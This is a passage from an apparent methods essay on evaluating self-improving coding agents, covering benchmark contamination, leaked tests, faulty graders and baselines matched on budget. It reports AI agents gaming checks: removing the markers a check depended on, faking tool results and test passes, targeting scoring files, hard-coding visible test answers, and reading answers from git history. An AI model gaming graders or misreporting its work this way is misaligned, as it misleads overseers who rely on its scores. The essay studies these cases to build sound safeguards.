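An earlier experiment, in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025), tried to allow for guessing by comparing SWE-bench with similar tasks. Models were given only a project's name and a bug report, and asked which file needed changing. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench Verified, but no more than 53% on tasks from projects outside SWE-bench. Those projects included NumPy and pandas, which are also popular and long public. In a second test, the models had to rewrite functions deleted from a file. Up to 35% of the five-token sequences in their answers matched the original code on SWE-bench tasks, compared with up to 18% on the other tasks.

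Neither result proves that a model memorised particular fixes. A programmer who has worked on Django for years also knows where its login code is, and that isn't cheating. But familiarity with Django doesn't help with a company's private code, so a score that depends on it is weak evidence of how well the agent would do there.

Disguising the tasks gives a better idea of how much familiarity adds to the score. Chen and colleagues reworded the problem descriptions, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code and rewrote the parts near the bug. They ran the projects' tests on the reordered and rewritten code to check that its behaviour, including the bug, had not changed. Together, these changes lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming had the largest effect of any single change. The same changes did not lower scores on tasks newer than the models,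 so they don't seem to make the work itself harder.

It did make agents take more steps, and more than 80% of the extra steps were spent exploring the code. A better search tool may therefore help more on unfamiliar code than on SWE-bench Verified, which is another way contamination can hide an improvement.

### How faulty tests reward memory

OpenAI also checked the tasks themselves. Its o3 model had not consistently solved 138 of them over 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each of these. They found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). OpenAI chose these tasks because they were hard, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of it.

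In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests require a detail that a correct solution doesn't need. One task, from the Python code checker Pylint, is to add support for type hints in diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention, so a correct solution fails if it gives the function another name. In 26 other tasks, the tests check for features that the description leaves out.

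A model that has memorised the original fix can pass a test even when the task description leaves out something the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that was missing from the description, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1. Some of the 31 successes may not have come from memory, but together they are worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark, which is more than Live-SWE-agent gained over mini-SWE-agent with any model.

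OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. When it questioned models about those tasks, it found fewer and milder cases of recall, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, withdraws the recommendation because so many of the tasks are faulty. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated the flagged tasks and found 200 broken, while a separate review by five engineers per task found 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

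The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%, so the leading model must also pass about a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes, but the reviewers found such tests in only about 4% to 9% of the benchmark. The other passes could come from recalled answers or from good guesses about unstated requirements. The audit can't separate the two because the reviewers checked for faulty tasks, not memorisation.

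### What this means for published gains

OpenAI used three tasks to illustrate recall, and all three are among the 200 on which Zhang and colleagues scored the DGM's best agent. This doesn't show that the DGM's model knew the answers, because the DGM ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and OpenAI tested newer models. Zhang and colleagues say that SWE-bench is probably in the training data of language models and that Polyglot is less likely to be.

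The DGM's scores fit the made-up example closely, which is worrying. The starting scaffold was limiting the models, but it could have been keeping them from using their skill, from recalling memorised answers, or both.

The best evidence that the gains came partly from skill is the test on the other benchmark, Polyglot. The agent from the SWE-bench search scored twice as high there as the starting agent, and remembering fixes to Django doesn't help with Polyglot's exercises. Those exercises are public too, so this doesn't rule out that the agent remembered them, but it would be surprising if memory explained the gains on both benchmarks.

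The disguise experiment gives a rough idea of how much memorised answers could inflate a gain. If disguising the tasks lowered the final agent's score by 14.4 points and didn't change the starting agent's, a 30-point gain would shrink to about 16 points, which is still large. A gain of 3 to 5 points, like those reported for Live-SWE-agent, could disappear. These examples are only illustrations, because Chen and colleagues didn't test self-modifying agents, and their disguise may not remove everything a model remembers.

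Later searches on SWE-bench Verified deserve more suspicion than the DGM, because they used newer models, whose training data is more likely to include the answers. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". Old results on the benchmark can still support a claim that a search repaired a poor scaffold, but a gain of a few points with a recent model is not good evidence of better programming unless the researchers report a check for memorisation.

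### Private tests in the DGM's diagnosis prompt

Answers can also leak during the search, even if they were not in the model's training data. When o1 diagnosed a failed task for the DGM, its prompt included the benchmark's private tests and their results. The agent solving the task had no access to them, but o1's advice could carry information from the tests into the agent's code, which would help the agent on its next attempt at the same task.

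Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and the modified code by hand and found nothing that looked like memorised answers or rules written for particular tests. They also argue that the improvements are general because they carry over to other tasks and models.

Inspection should catch an agent that stores ready-made solutions. It is less likely to catch advice that sounds general but happens to suit these tests, such as always copying the wording of a project's existing error messages. The results with other models don't help either, because Zhang and colleagues tested them on the same benchmark, and a trick written into the scaffold for those tasks would work with any model. The Polyglot result is much better evidence, because SWE-bench tests contain no answers to Polyglot's exercises.

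Researchers could check this more directly by using the public logs to calculate the gain on only the tasks whose tests o1 never saw. There are at least about 120 of these among the 200 tasks, because the run had 80 iterations and each diagnosis showed o1 at most one failed task. A large gain on them would show that leaked tests weren't the main cause. A small gain would be harder to interpret, because the tasks chosen for diagnosis had each been failed by some parent and so had more room for improvement.

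The simplest solution is to withhold the tests. In the *Mendel Gödel Machine*, a later system of the same kind, agents had no access to private tests or detailed test results during the search. The diagnoses used records of the agents' own attempts and whether they had succeeded. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, the score still rose from 68.3% to 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks and from 50.8% to 93.2% on 60 Polyglot exercises. Withholding tests prevents leaks during the search, but the developers warn that their benchmarks may already overlap with the model's training data.

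### Answers in the project's history and on the web

An agent may also look up the answer. Benchmarks of this kind set a project back to its state before a bug was fixed, but the project's stored history may still contain the fix. An agent can then read the solution by running an ordinary command such as `git log -p`.

The public version of SWE-Bench Pro includes later repository history, which can reveal answers. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compares scores with and without this history. Removing it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.5% to 50.6%, Sonnet 4.6's by 3.7 points and GPT-5.4's by 3.3 points. The effect was much larger when agents were instructed to inspect the history. Access to it then raised the scores of two Qwen models by 17% and 21%.

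This shows that an advantage available to both agents need not cancel out. A self-modifying agent could easily add the same instruction to its own prompt, since reading a project's history is a sensible habit for a programmer. The score would go up, the search would keep the change, and anyone reading the code would see reasonable advice. This differs from deliberately exploiting a grader because no agent has to intend to cheat.

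An agent with web access can also find the answers online. *GameLogicBench* (2026) tests coding agents on video-game logic and includes tasks taken from public projects. It compared five combinations of model and agent with and without a network connection. When connected, four of the five retrieved the original project's code, and those four scored higher than they did offline.

Blocking ordinary web access may not stop an agent from finding leaked answers. According to the description of its shell tool, the DGM's starting agent has no internet access but can download common Python packages from a mirror. Django is one such package, and its later releases contain the fixes for older bugs. An agent could download a later release to check its work or install a missing dependency, then find the answer in it. The DGM's public logs should show whether this ever happened.

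### When a discovery may be recall

A model may have memorised how to build a good agent, as well as solutions to tasks. People had already published coding agents with features like those that the DGM's search added, such as string replacement and using another model to choose the best solution, and o1 or Claude may have been trained on descriptions of them. In their prompt for o1, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the agent easily recognises common tools such as file editors.

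We can't tell from the list of changes whether the models remembered these features or worked them out from the failures. The agent is equally useful either way, because a recalled tool works as well as an invented one. Recall doesn't undermine the fixed-improver control either, because both searches use the same models and can recall the same designs.

Recall of published designs would weaken any prediction about how far the process can go. A search that draws on those designs should improve quickly from a weak start and slow down as it runs out of them. The DGM finished close to the best public agents that used the same model, which is consistent with recall. But a search that invented its own tools might also stop at about that level if the model could do no better.

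As the field grows, it will become harder to tell whether an agent discovered an improvement or recalled it from training. Zhang and colleagues published the code for their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and the changes that led to its best agents, so a model trained since then may start its own search with the DGM's results already in its training data.

One inexpensive test is to show the model the starting agent before the search and ask it, in 20 separate conversations, which improvements it would make. If those lists include most of the improvements the search later finds, the search was mainly choosing among ideas the model could already suggest. A stricter test would start from an agent that already has the standard published tools, or use a kind of task for which nobody has published an agent.

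### Checks before, during and after the search

The easiest precautions come before the search starts. Researchers should remove the project's later history, turn off the network, and limit any package mirror to releases that existed when the bug was reported. They should also keep private tests out of every prompt, including prompts to helper models.

*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a cruder approach, which is to forbid the commands that display history. If an agent's settings don't allow commands to be blocked, the researchers search its log afterwards and count a successful attempt as a failure if it used one of them. This is easy to apply to an existing benchmark, but it also penalises agents that only read old history, as a programmer might. Deleting the later history avoids that problem. The researchers accept that blocking web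 access removes some legitimate information, because some bug reports contain links.

Even with these precautions, someone has to read the logs. *GameLogicBench* first searched them for web addresses, queries and shell commands, then checked what the agent had received. The second step matters because many downloads are harmless. Reviewers should also look for knowledge with no visible source, such as GPT-5.2's remark about a later version of Django.

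*SWE Atlas* (2026) also compares each successful solution with the reference fix. If models were copying from memory, many solutions would be nearly identical to that fix. The comparison works best for long solutions, because short ones may match by chance. It can also miss cases where a model remembers the idea of a fix but writes it differently.

Tasks newer than the model's training data give stronger evidence. They have to be newer than the training data of every model in the loop, since a helper model with more recent knowledge could supply an answer. Liang and colleagues collected 217 issues from the projects in SWE-bench, most reported after the benchmark's original cutoff. Tasks like these help separate memory of the benchmark from familiarity with its projects, but they may still be in a recent model's training data.

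Researchers should run both the starting and final agents on the old and new tasks, and report the two gains separately. In the made-up example, the gain would be 27 points on the old tasks and about 5 on the new ones, if the new tasks were as hard as the unmemorised old ones. With 200 old tasks and 100 new ones, the standard error of that 22-point gap is about 7 points, so the gap is large enough to detect. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about 400 tasks of each kind when success rates are near 50%, but Chen and colleagues point out that regularly updated benchmarks are still limited in size and variety.

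New tasks may also be harder or easier than old ones, which can change the gain regardless of memory. Disguised tasks avoid this problem because each one has an original to compare it with. If the final agent beats the starting agent by 27 points on the original tasks and by 12 on the disguised ones, familiarity probably accounts for much of the difference. The disguise needs to change the names of files and functions as well as the description, because those names identify the project. Researchers should also try the disguise on new tasks, as Chen and colleagues did, to check that it doesn't favour one agent for reasons other than familiarity.

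If a project can't produce new or disguised tasks, it can screen the old ones for memorisation. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic does this for several versions of SWE-bench and leaves tasks that show signs of memorisation out of its headline scores. A comparison of two agents is more informative if it reports the gain separately for the tasks that show these signs and the tasks that don't. Researchers should screen the tasks using the model alone, before either agent attempts them. If they identify memorised tasks from the final agent's successes, they will also remove some tasks that the agent really solved.

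## Checking that the grader measures the skill

A faulty grader can give credit for code that doesn't work, or for no answer at all. Most of the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified reject correct solutions, but accepting bad ones is more dangerous in a search, because the search keeps whatever raises the score.

### Why a search finds faults that a single test misses

Suppose one in 50 code changes passes the grader without making the agent better at the task. A researcher who tests one modified agent has a 2% chance of getting such a change. A search with 80 variants has about an 80% chance (1 − 0.98⁸⁰) of producing at least one, even if no agent is trying to cheat.

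The search then builds on the false score. In the DGM, a new variant with a false score of 100% is about twice as likely to be chosen as a parent as one that truly scores 50%, and about 21 times as likely as one that truly scores 20%. Its children inherit the trick, so they become likely parents too. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single solution of this kind can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless.

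Held-out tasks offer little protection if the same grader marks them, because a trick that fools the grader will usually work on them too.

The tricks are also hard to foresee. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) draws on the experience of people who used AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs to solve mathematical problems. One user's search created a new type of list and redefined what its length meant. A language model reviewed the grader for known weaknesses before each search and caught many common ones, but new tricks still often appeared during the search.

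### The DGM and invented tool results

Zhang and colleagues saw this in a side experiment with the DGM. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) had a very long record of earlier work in its prompt, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without using the tool. In one log it wrote that six tests had passed, although it hadn't run any. Zhang and colleagues had the DGM try to fix this fault, known as hallucinated tool use.

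The search ran for 150 iterations and tested each variant on three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, a variant earned one point if its log contained no invented tool results, and a second point if it also used real tools in every call to Claude. Its score was the average across tasks. To detect invented results, the agent's code added markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in Claude's own text, Claude must have been imitating a tool call.

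One variant scored 1.67 without evading the check. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and tried several remedies, such as deleting invented results from the text. Another variant scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications without solving the problem. It had stopped writing the markers that the check looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone.

This could not be seen in the score. Zhang and colleagues traced it to the code change that produced the variant, which clearly removed the markers. If they had only reported the highest-scoring variant, they would have claimed to have solved the problem completely.

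They had also hidden the checking functions from the agents during self-modification, and found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when they didn't. Hiding the functions wasn't enough, though, because the check still relied on a log written by code that the agent could change. Recording tool use outside the scaffold would have closed this loophole. The DGM's main results don't have this weakness because the SWE-bench score comes from running a project's tests, not from the agent's log.

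### What other searches have found

*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) evolved scaffolds for writing code that must work and withstand a known attack. In one version of the search, the model proposing changes could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any variant that passed at least as many functional tests as before. The combined score on 30 search tasks rose from 46.7% for the starting agent to 100%. But when the researchers read the winning variant's logs, they found that its code was not secure.

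That happened with the grader's files fully protected. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues removed the protection, and the agent immediately targeted the file that calculated the score. The reported score was then 100% on every measure.

Yu and colleagues also ran the DGM on these tasks and repeatedly got variants whose code made assumptions about the search tasks, such as that every bug would be the same kind of memory error. The combined score, averaged over three runs, rose 13 points on the search tasks but fell 3 points, or about one task in 30, on tasks with unfamiliar kinds of crash. Held-out tasks do catch this kind of shortcut, because it relies on the search tasks rather than the grader.

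*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem with two sets of tests for each of 30 programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. On one task, writing a C compiler, a search produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. But the search selected another program it had produced, which just looked up stored answers to the visible tests and passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones.

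Such blatant cheating was rare. More often, an agent had built features that worked separately but not together. One database program, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call any gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking. That is a broad use of the term, since some of these programs may just be unfinished, but the error in the visible score is equally large whatever the cause. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and in some settings the largest gaps widened.

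A search can produce an agent that exploits graders less often than the one it started from. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested agents from one run of AIDE², which chooses its rewrites by hidden scores. The agents had to speed up small programs for graphics processors, a task the search hadn't used, and the researchers checked how much of each speedup remained in real use. The starting agent exploited the speed test in 55% of 38 cases and the final agent in 32%, compared with 39% for an agent built by people.

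The drop from 55% to 32% is nine cases, about two standard errors if the results are independent, and it comes from a single run. The final agent's lead over the human-built one is only three cases. These results are encouraging evidence for selecting on hidden scores, but Srikanth and colleagues didn't run the same search with visible scores, so they can't tell whether hiding the scores caused the improvement.

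The final AIDE² agent also patched one task's scoring script, which had crashed on all its test cases if any one of them failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent could have exploited the fault instead. But even a helpful repair complicates the comparison, because the final agent may now get credit on that task for work that would have earned the starting agent nothing. The researchers should make the repair themselves and score both agents again.

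### Two ways for a benchmark to go wrong

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) collects 17 widely used agent benchmarks, introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and distinguishes two requirements. A benchmark has outcome validity if the grader passes an agent exactly when the agent has completed the task. It has task validity if an agent can complete the task exactly when the agent has the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

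A grader that accepts a broken bug fix lacks outcome validity. If the agent can find the correct fix in a file left on the computer, the grader may be right to pass the fix, but the benchmark lacks task validity because the task no longer measures programming. Zhu and colleagues examined ten of the 17 benchmarks in detail and found problems with outcome validity in seven and with task validity in seven.

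τ-bench tests whether an agent can handle customer requests. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The agent should refuse these requests, and the grader passes it if the booking records stay the same. An agent that returned empty responses therefore scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o that tried to help the customers scored 35%.

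If someone started a self-improvement search from that GPT-4o agent, a change that made it do nothing would count as a 3-point improvement. A subtler change, such as refusing any request that looks difficult, could raise the score further and would look like good judgement to anyone reading the code.

Other benchmarks had errors of similar size. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, by altering the tests instead of doing the work. KernelBench, a set of tasks in writing fast programs for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its tests varied the numbers in the input but never its shape. Graders can also be too harsh. Changes to real websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's web-browser section, and one agent's score was 28 points too low.

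Zhu and colleagues describe these benchmarks as they stood in 2025. The benchmarks' developers may have fixed them since, so the version used in a published comparison is worth checking.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Researchers who catch an agent cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced this decision with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

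METR reports a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by the time a person would need, not by how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
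|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | — |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gives a result far beyond the range in which METR's tasks are reliable. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The usual rule, which counts them as failures, gives the tightest estimate, but it depends on METR catching the cheating. It may also underrate the model, which might have been able to solve those tasks honestly.

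METR also believes that the wording of the scaffold's prompts and the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. This matters for self-improvement because an agent can rewrite its own prompts. Two agents with the same model may therefore cheat at different rates, and the measured gain then depends on how cheating is scored. Suppose that, out of 200 tasks, the starting agent solves 60 honestly and cheats on 4, while the final agent solves 70 honestly and cheats on 30.

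| Treatment of cheating attempts | Starting agent | Final agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 30.0% | 35.0% | 5.0 |
| Leave out | 30.6% | 41.2% | 10.6 |
| Count as successes | 32.0% | 50.0% | 18.0 |

Leaving out the attempts where an agent cheated can bias the comparison, because it removes 30 tasks from the final agent's total and only 4 from the other's. If agents cheat mostly on tasks they can't solve, the final agent gets an easier test.

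### Testing the grader before the search

The easiest check is to run an agent that does nothing. On SWE-bench Verified it should score zero, because each task includes a test that fails until the bug is fixed. If it scores above zero on any benchmark, researchers should publish its score beside the others and either remove the tasks it passes or report them separately. They should also submit the reference solutions. If those score below 100%, the grader is rejecting correct work.

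The agent must not be able to alter how it is graded. Yu and colleagues run each evaluation in an isolated container with no network connection, and they restore the scoring files after every modification in case the agent has changed them. The agent can rewrite any part of itself but nothing that determines its score. Any log the grader uses should also be recorded outside the scaffold.

Researchers also need to write down in advance what counts as cheating and how they will score it. The best default is to score cheating as failure, because an agent can then gain from it only if the cheating goes undetected. If researchers find a loophole during the search, they should close it and rescore the archive, since the variants that used it may already have many descendants.

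It can help to have a second model inspect promising variants during the search, as *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* proposes, and to bar suspicious ones from becoming parents. But the search will then favour variants that get past the inspector, so the inspector's approval is no longer independent evidence about the final agent. Yu and colleagues propose planting known shortcuts in copies of real variants to find out what an inspector misses, and planting legitimate edits that look suspicious to see whether it rejects good work.

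### Checking the final agent's successes

A second grader that played no part in the search should mark both the starting and the final agent, to check whether the gain still appears. For coding tasks, this could be a new set of tests for the same problems, written by someone who hasn't seen either agent's solutions, or engineers who judge whether they would accept each fix. If money is short, grading a random sample of tasks is enough.

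Someone should also read a random sample of the final agent's passes, checking both the logs and the submitted code. If 10% of the passes are undeserved, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. Even if the sample contains none, the true share could still be nearly 10%. For an agent that passes 100 of 200 tasks, undeserved passes could then add up to 5 percentage points to the score, enough to explain a small gain but not a 30-point one.

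When the gain is small, it is better to read the final agent's work on every task that it passed and the starting agent failed, because the gain comes from those tasks. Whoever reads this work should also see some of the starting agent's passes, without knowing which agent produced each one, so that they judge both agents by the same standard.

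## Comparing with simple search on the same budget

A search that scores 80 variants has 80 chances to find a good one, and so does any other method that produces 80 variants, even if it learns nothing along the way. To find out what the search itself adds, researchers have to compare it with the simplest method that uses the same budget.

### Independent and conditioned sampling

Gideoni and colleagues propose two such methods for searches that write programs. In one, independent sampling, the model writes many separate programs without feedback, and the researchers keep the best one. This is the random sampling from the AIME experiment.

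Conditioned sampling works in rounds. The first round is the same as independent sampling. In later rounds, the prompt also contains a few programs drawn at random from those that ran successfully in the previous round. The model can build on earlier work, but high-scoring programs are no more likely to be shown than others. In the mathematical experiments, each prompt contained three earlier programs with their scores, each round produced 20 new programs, and the method started over with no earlier programs after ten rounds.

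Evolutionary systems such as ShinkaEvolve choose earlier programs for a mix of quality and variety and have tens of settings. Conditioned sampling has three settings, and independent sampling has none.

### Results on three kinds of task

Besides the AIME scaffolds, Gideoni and colleagues tried both methods on mathematical problems, machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, and optimisation tasks that are too hard to solve exactly. In the competitions, they compared against AIDE, a system designed for that kind of work.

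| Tasks | Budget per task | Evolutionary system | Independent sampling matched or beat it | Conditioned sampling matched or beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 6 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 | 6 |
| 10 optimisation tasks | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 | 8 |

These counts make independent sampling look better than it was. Only conditioned sampling kept up on every kind of task. All three methods tied on two of the maths problems. On the other seven, independent sampling won two and lost five, while conditioned sampling won four and lost three. Independent sampling also lost eight of the ten competitions. It did well only on the optimisation tasks, and even there an equally good method would win eight or more out of ten by chance about 5% of the time.

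Both methods also had to be made more complex for the competitions. The programs almost never ran on the first try, so Gideoni and colleagues added a step in which the model repaired each program until it worked.

ShinkaEvolve had a fair chance in these tests. Gideoni and colleagues adjusted its settings for the mathematical problems because it was not competitive under its default settings, and one of its developers, Robert Lange, helped with the runs. But it was run only once on each mathematical problem, so luck could have decided several of the close results.

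The budgets were also modest, though at least as large as usual for such experiments. One problem was to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. ShinkaEvolve found an arrangement with 402 spheres, and both sampling methods reached 438. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had found 593, probably with much more money and expert knowledge. Because all the methods finished so far below a known result, their ranking at $20 is weak evidence of how they would rank at $2,000.

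The main limit in applying these results to self-improvement is that the searches produced programs, not agents that edit themselves. The model writing the programs did not get better at it during the search. A self-modifying agent might, and sampling from the starting agent would miss that benefit.

### Prompts and problem formulations

A comparison can also go wrong because one method gets more help. Expert hints raised ShinkaEvolve's success at circle packing from one run in three to all three. The hints included the best known result, a suggestion to put larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and the name of a software package for adjusting the radii.

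Giving every method the same hints doesn't necessarily make the comparison fair. When Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve's prompt for the two sampling methods, both did worse than with a minimal prompt. The sum of the radii fell from 2.632 to 2.626 with independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 with conditioned sampling. They suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints after seeing what their own system got wrong. In an earlier version of the experiment, giving independent sampling a function that computes the best radii exactly enabled it to match ShinkaEvolve's best packing within 1,000 programs.

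Single results like these could be due to chance, but they suggest that prompt tuning should count toward the budget. Researchers can give every method the same minimal prompt, as Gideoni and colleagues did in their main comparison, or use the same number of trials to tune each method's prompt.

How people set up a problem can matter more than which method they choose. One of the nine problems is to make a mathematical bound as small as possible. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all the methods in the comparison also reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could combine eight terms instead of four, and rescaled the terms to avoid rounding errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods reached 0.3482, an improvement more than ten times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

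For a self-modifying agent, the equivalent is the list of things a variant may change. If the search can add tools, call the model several times per task and edit its own prompts, the simple method must be able to do the same.

### Tests with larger budgets

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They ran each of three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 programs per run. They also drew 8,000 independent programs per task, then compared the best scores from the two methods at the same number of tokens.

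The table shows how much higher the evolutionary systems scored than independent sampling, from the weakest system to the strongest. The tests with the second and third models left out some tasks.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles (geometry) | 23–28% | 17–26% | — |
| Circle packing | 1–4% | 1–7% | — |
| Cheap data transfer | −1 to 5% | — | 53–59% |
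| Transaction scheduling | 2–4% | — | 15–25% |
| Running a language-model server | 0% | — | 6–15% |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 system-task pairings. Oved and colleagues conclude that the advantage largely vanishes at equal cost. This does not hold as a general rule, since with Gemini evolution won all nine pairings, three of them by more than half.

A small percentage difference can also matter. On circle packing, 4% separates a sum of radii of about 2.53 from one of about 2.63, and the record before AlphaEvolve was 2.634. The comparison also covers only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs' budget, because the 8,000 independent programs used far fewer tokens. At that point, evolution's scores were still rising and sampling's had nearly levelled off, so longer runs would probably favour evolution.

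These results also depend on an audit. Before the audit, one of AdaEvolve's transaction schedulers scored about five times as high as the best independent program because the grader accepted a schedule containing only 3 of the 300 transactions. After Oved and colleagues required complete schedules from both methods, AdaEvolve's lead on that task shrank to 2%.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) also reports better results from evolution than from prompting alone. The task was to write programs that control a mobile network, and every method could ask Claude Haiku 4.5 for 64 programs per run. Over ten runs each, all three versions of evolution kept improving as they produced more programs, while prompting alone gained little after its first few. Later requests in an evolutionary search usually cost more than fresh ones, so the budgets may not have been equal. But since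 prompting alone had almost stopped improving, extra attempts would probably not have closed the gap.

Some developers of evolutionary systems have begun to run stricter comparisons themselves. *TurboEvolve* (2026) reruns three competing systems at matched cost instead of copying their published scores. It also tests the effect of generating several programs in one request by comparing its system with a version that makes a separate request for each program. Because both versions keep the rest of the evolutionary search, this test can't replace a comparison with plain sampling.

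*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proposes a third simple method: repeatedly asking for edits to the best program found so far. It needs no archive and no rule for choosing among parents. It is better suited than independent sampling to tasks like the Heilbronn problem, where further edits to a good program keep improving it.

### What "the same budget" can mean

| Unit | What can still differ |
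|---|---|
| Variants scored | The cost of writing and testing each one |
| Task attempts | The tokens used per attempt and the cost of writing variants |
| Tokens | The price per token and the cost of running tests |
| Dollars | Prices on different dates |
| Hours | The number of computers working at once |

Researchers usually report the budget of an evolutionary search as the number of programs it produced. In Oved and colleagues' main experiment, producing one evolved program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, depending on the system and the task. An independent program took only 4,000 to 6,000, because its prompt contained no earlier code. On one task, the system that used the most tokens per program used 1.9 times as many as the system that used the fewest.

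Measuring the budget in tokens instead of programs reversed one result. On the data-transfer task, OpenEvolve scored 2% higher than independent sampling with the same number of programs, 1% higher with the same number of requests to the model, and 1% lower with the same number of tokens. The 95% interval for the token comparison runs from 3% lower to 12% higher, so it's not clear which method is better. Across all 15 pairings, switching from programs to tokens cut evolution's average advantage only from 8.5% to 6.9%. Independent sampling got about six times as many attempts, but by then extra attempts added very little.

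Whether the unit used to measure the budget matters depends mainly on the cost of testing. In a made-up example, independent variants have an average true ability of 40%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The expected true ability of the best variant is 44.6% out of 10 and about 47.0% out of 60, if the scores are accurate enough to identify it. An evolutionary search reaches 46% with 10 variants, but writing each one costs $6, compared with $1 for sampling.

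| Budget for each method | Evolutionary search | Independent sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 variants | 46% | 44.6% |
| $60, if testing is free | 46% (10 variants) | 47.0% (60 variants) |
| $3,560, if testing costs $350 per variant | 46% (10 variants) | 44.6% (10 variants) |

Sampling does better only when testing is free. Testing is nearly free for circle packing, where a computer checks an answer in moments, but not for coding agents. Zhang and colleagues estimate that running a DGM variant on 60 tasks costs $350. At that price, the savings on writing variants are too small to pay for even one more.

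Task attempts are a reasonable unit for self-modifying agents if they cost about the same, but they often don't. A variant that drafts three solutions and picks one may cost three times as much per task as the starting agent, so a search that favours such variants will spend more than sampling on the same number of attempts. Dollars reflect this difference, which makes them the best unit for the main comparison. Token counts should be reported too, because they remain comparable when prices change.

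The comparison changes again when the budget is measured in hours. ShinkaEvolve took about 10 hours on each of Gideoni and colleagues' mathematical problems, while the sampling methods took 1 to 3 hours because they could write and test many programs at the same time. An evolutionary search has to wait for earlier results to build on.

Even with a fixed unit, researchers have to decide how to divide the budget between more runs and longer ones. Oved and colleagues showed in *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) that this choice can change which system wins. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve came first when each system had one run, but EvoX came first when each had 40 runs and kept its best result. The best division also differed between systems. On the server task, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 programs each, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 programs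 each. Giving both systems the same number of runs may therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

### The Mendel Gödel Machine's comparison

*Mendel Gödel Machine* compares its system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine on a budget of 200 evaluations and 24 expansions. An evaluation is one agent's attempt at one task, and an expansion is one self-modification. Both systems started from the same agent and used the same model.

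In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the agent sees the log of one failed task before it modifies itself. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, it can also compare two of its own attempts, or its own attempt with another agent's attempt at the same task. These comparisons use existing logs, so they require no extra evaluations.

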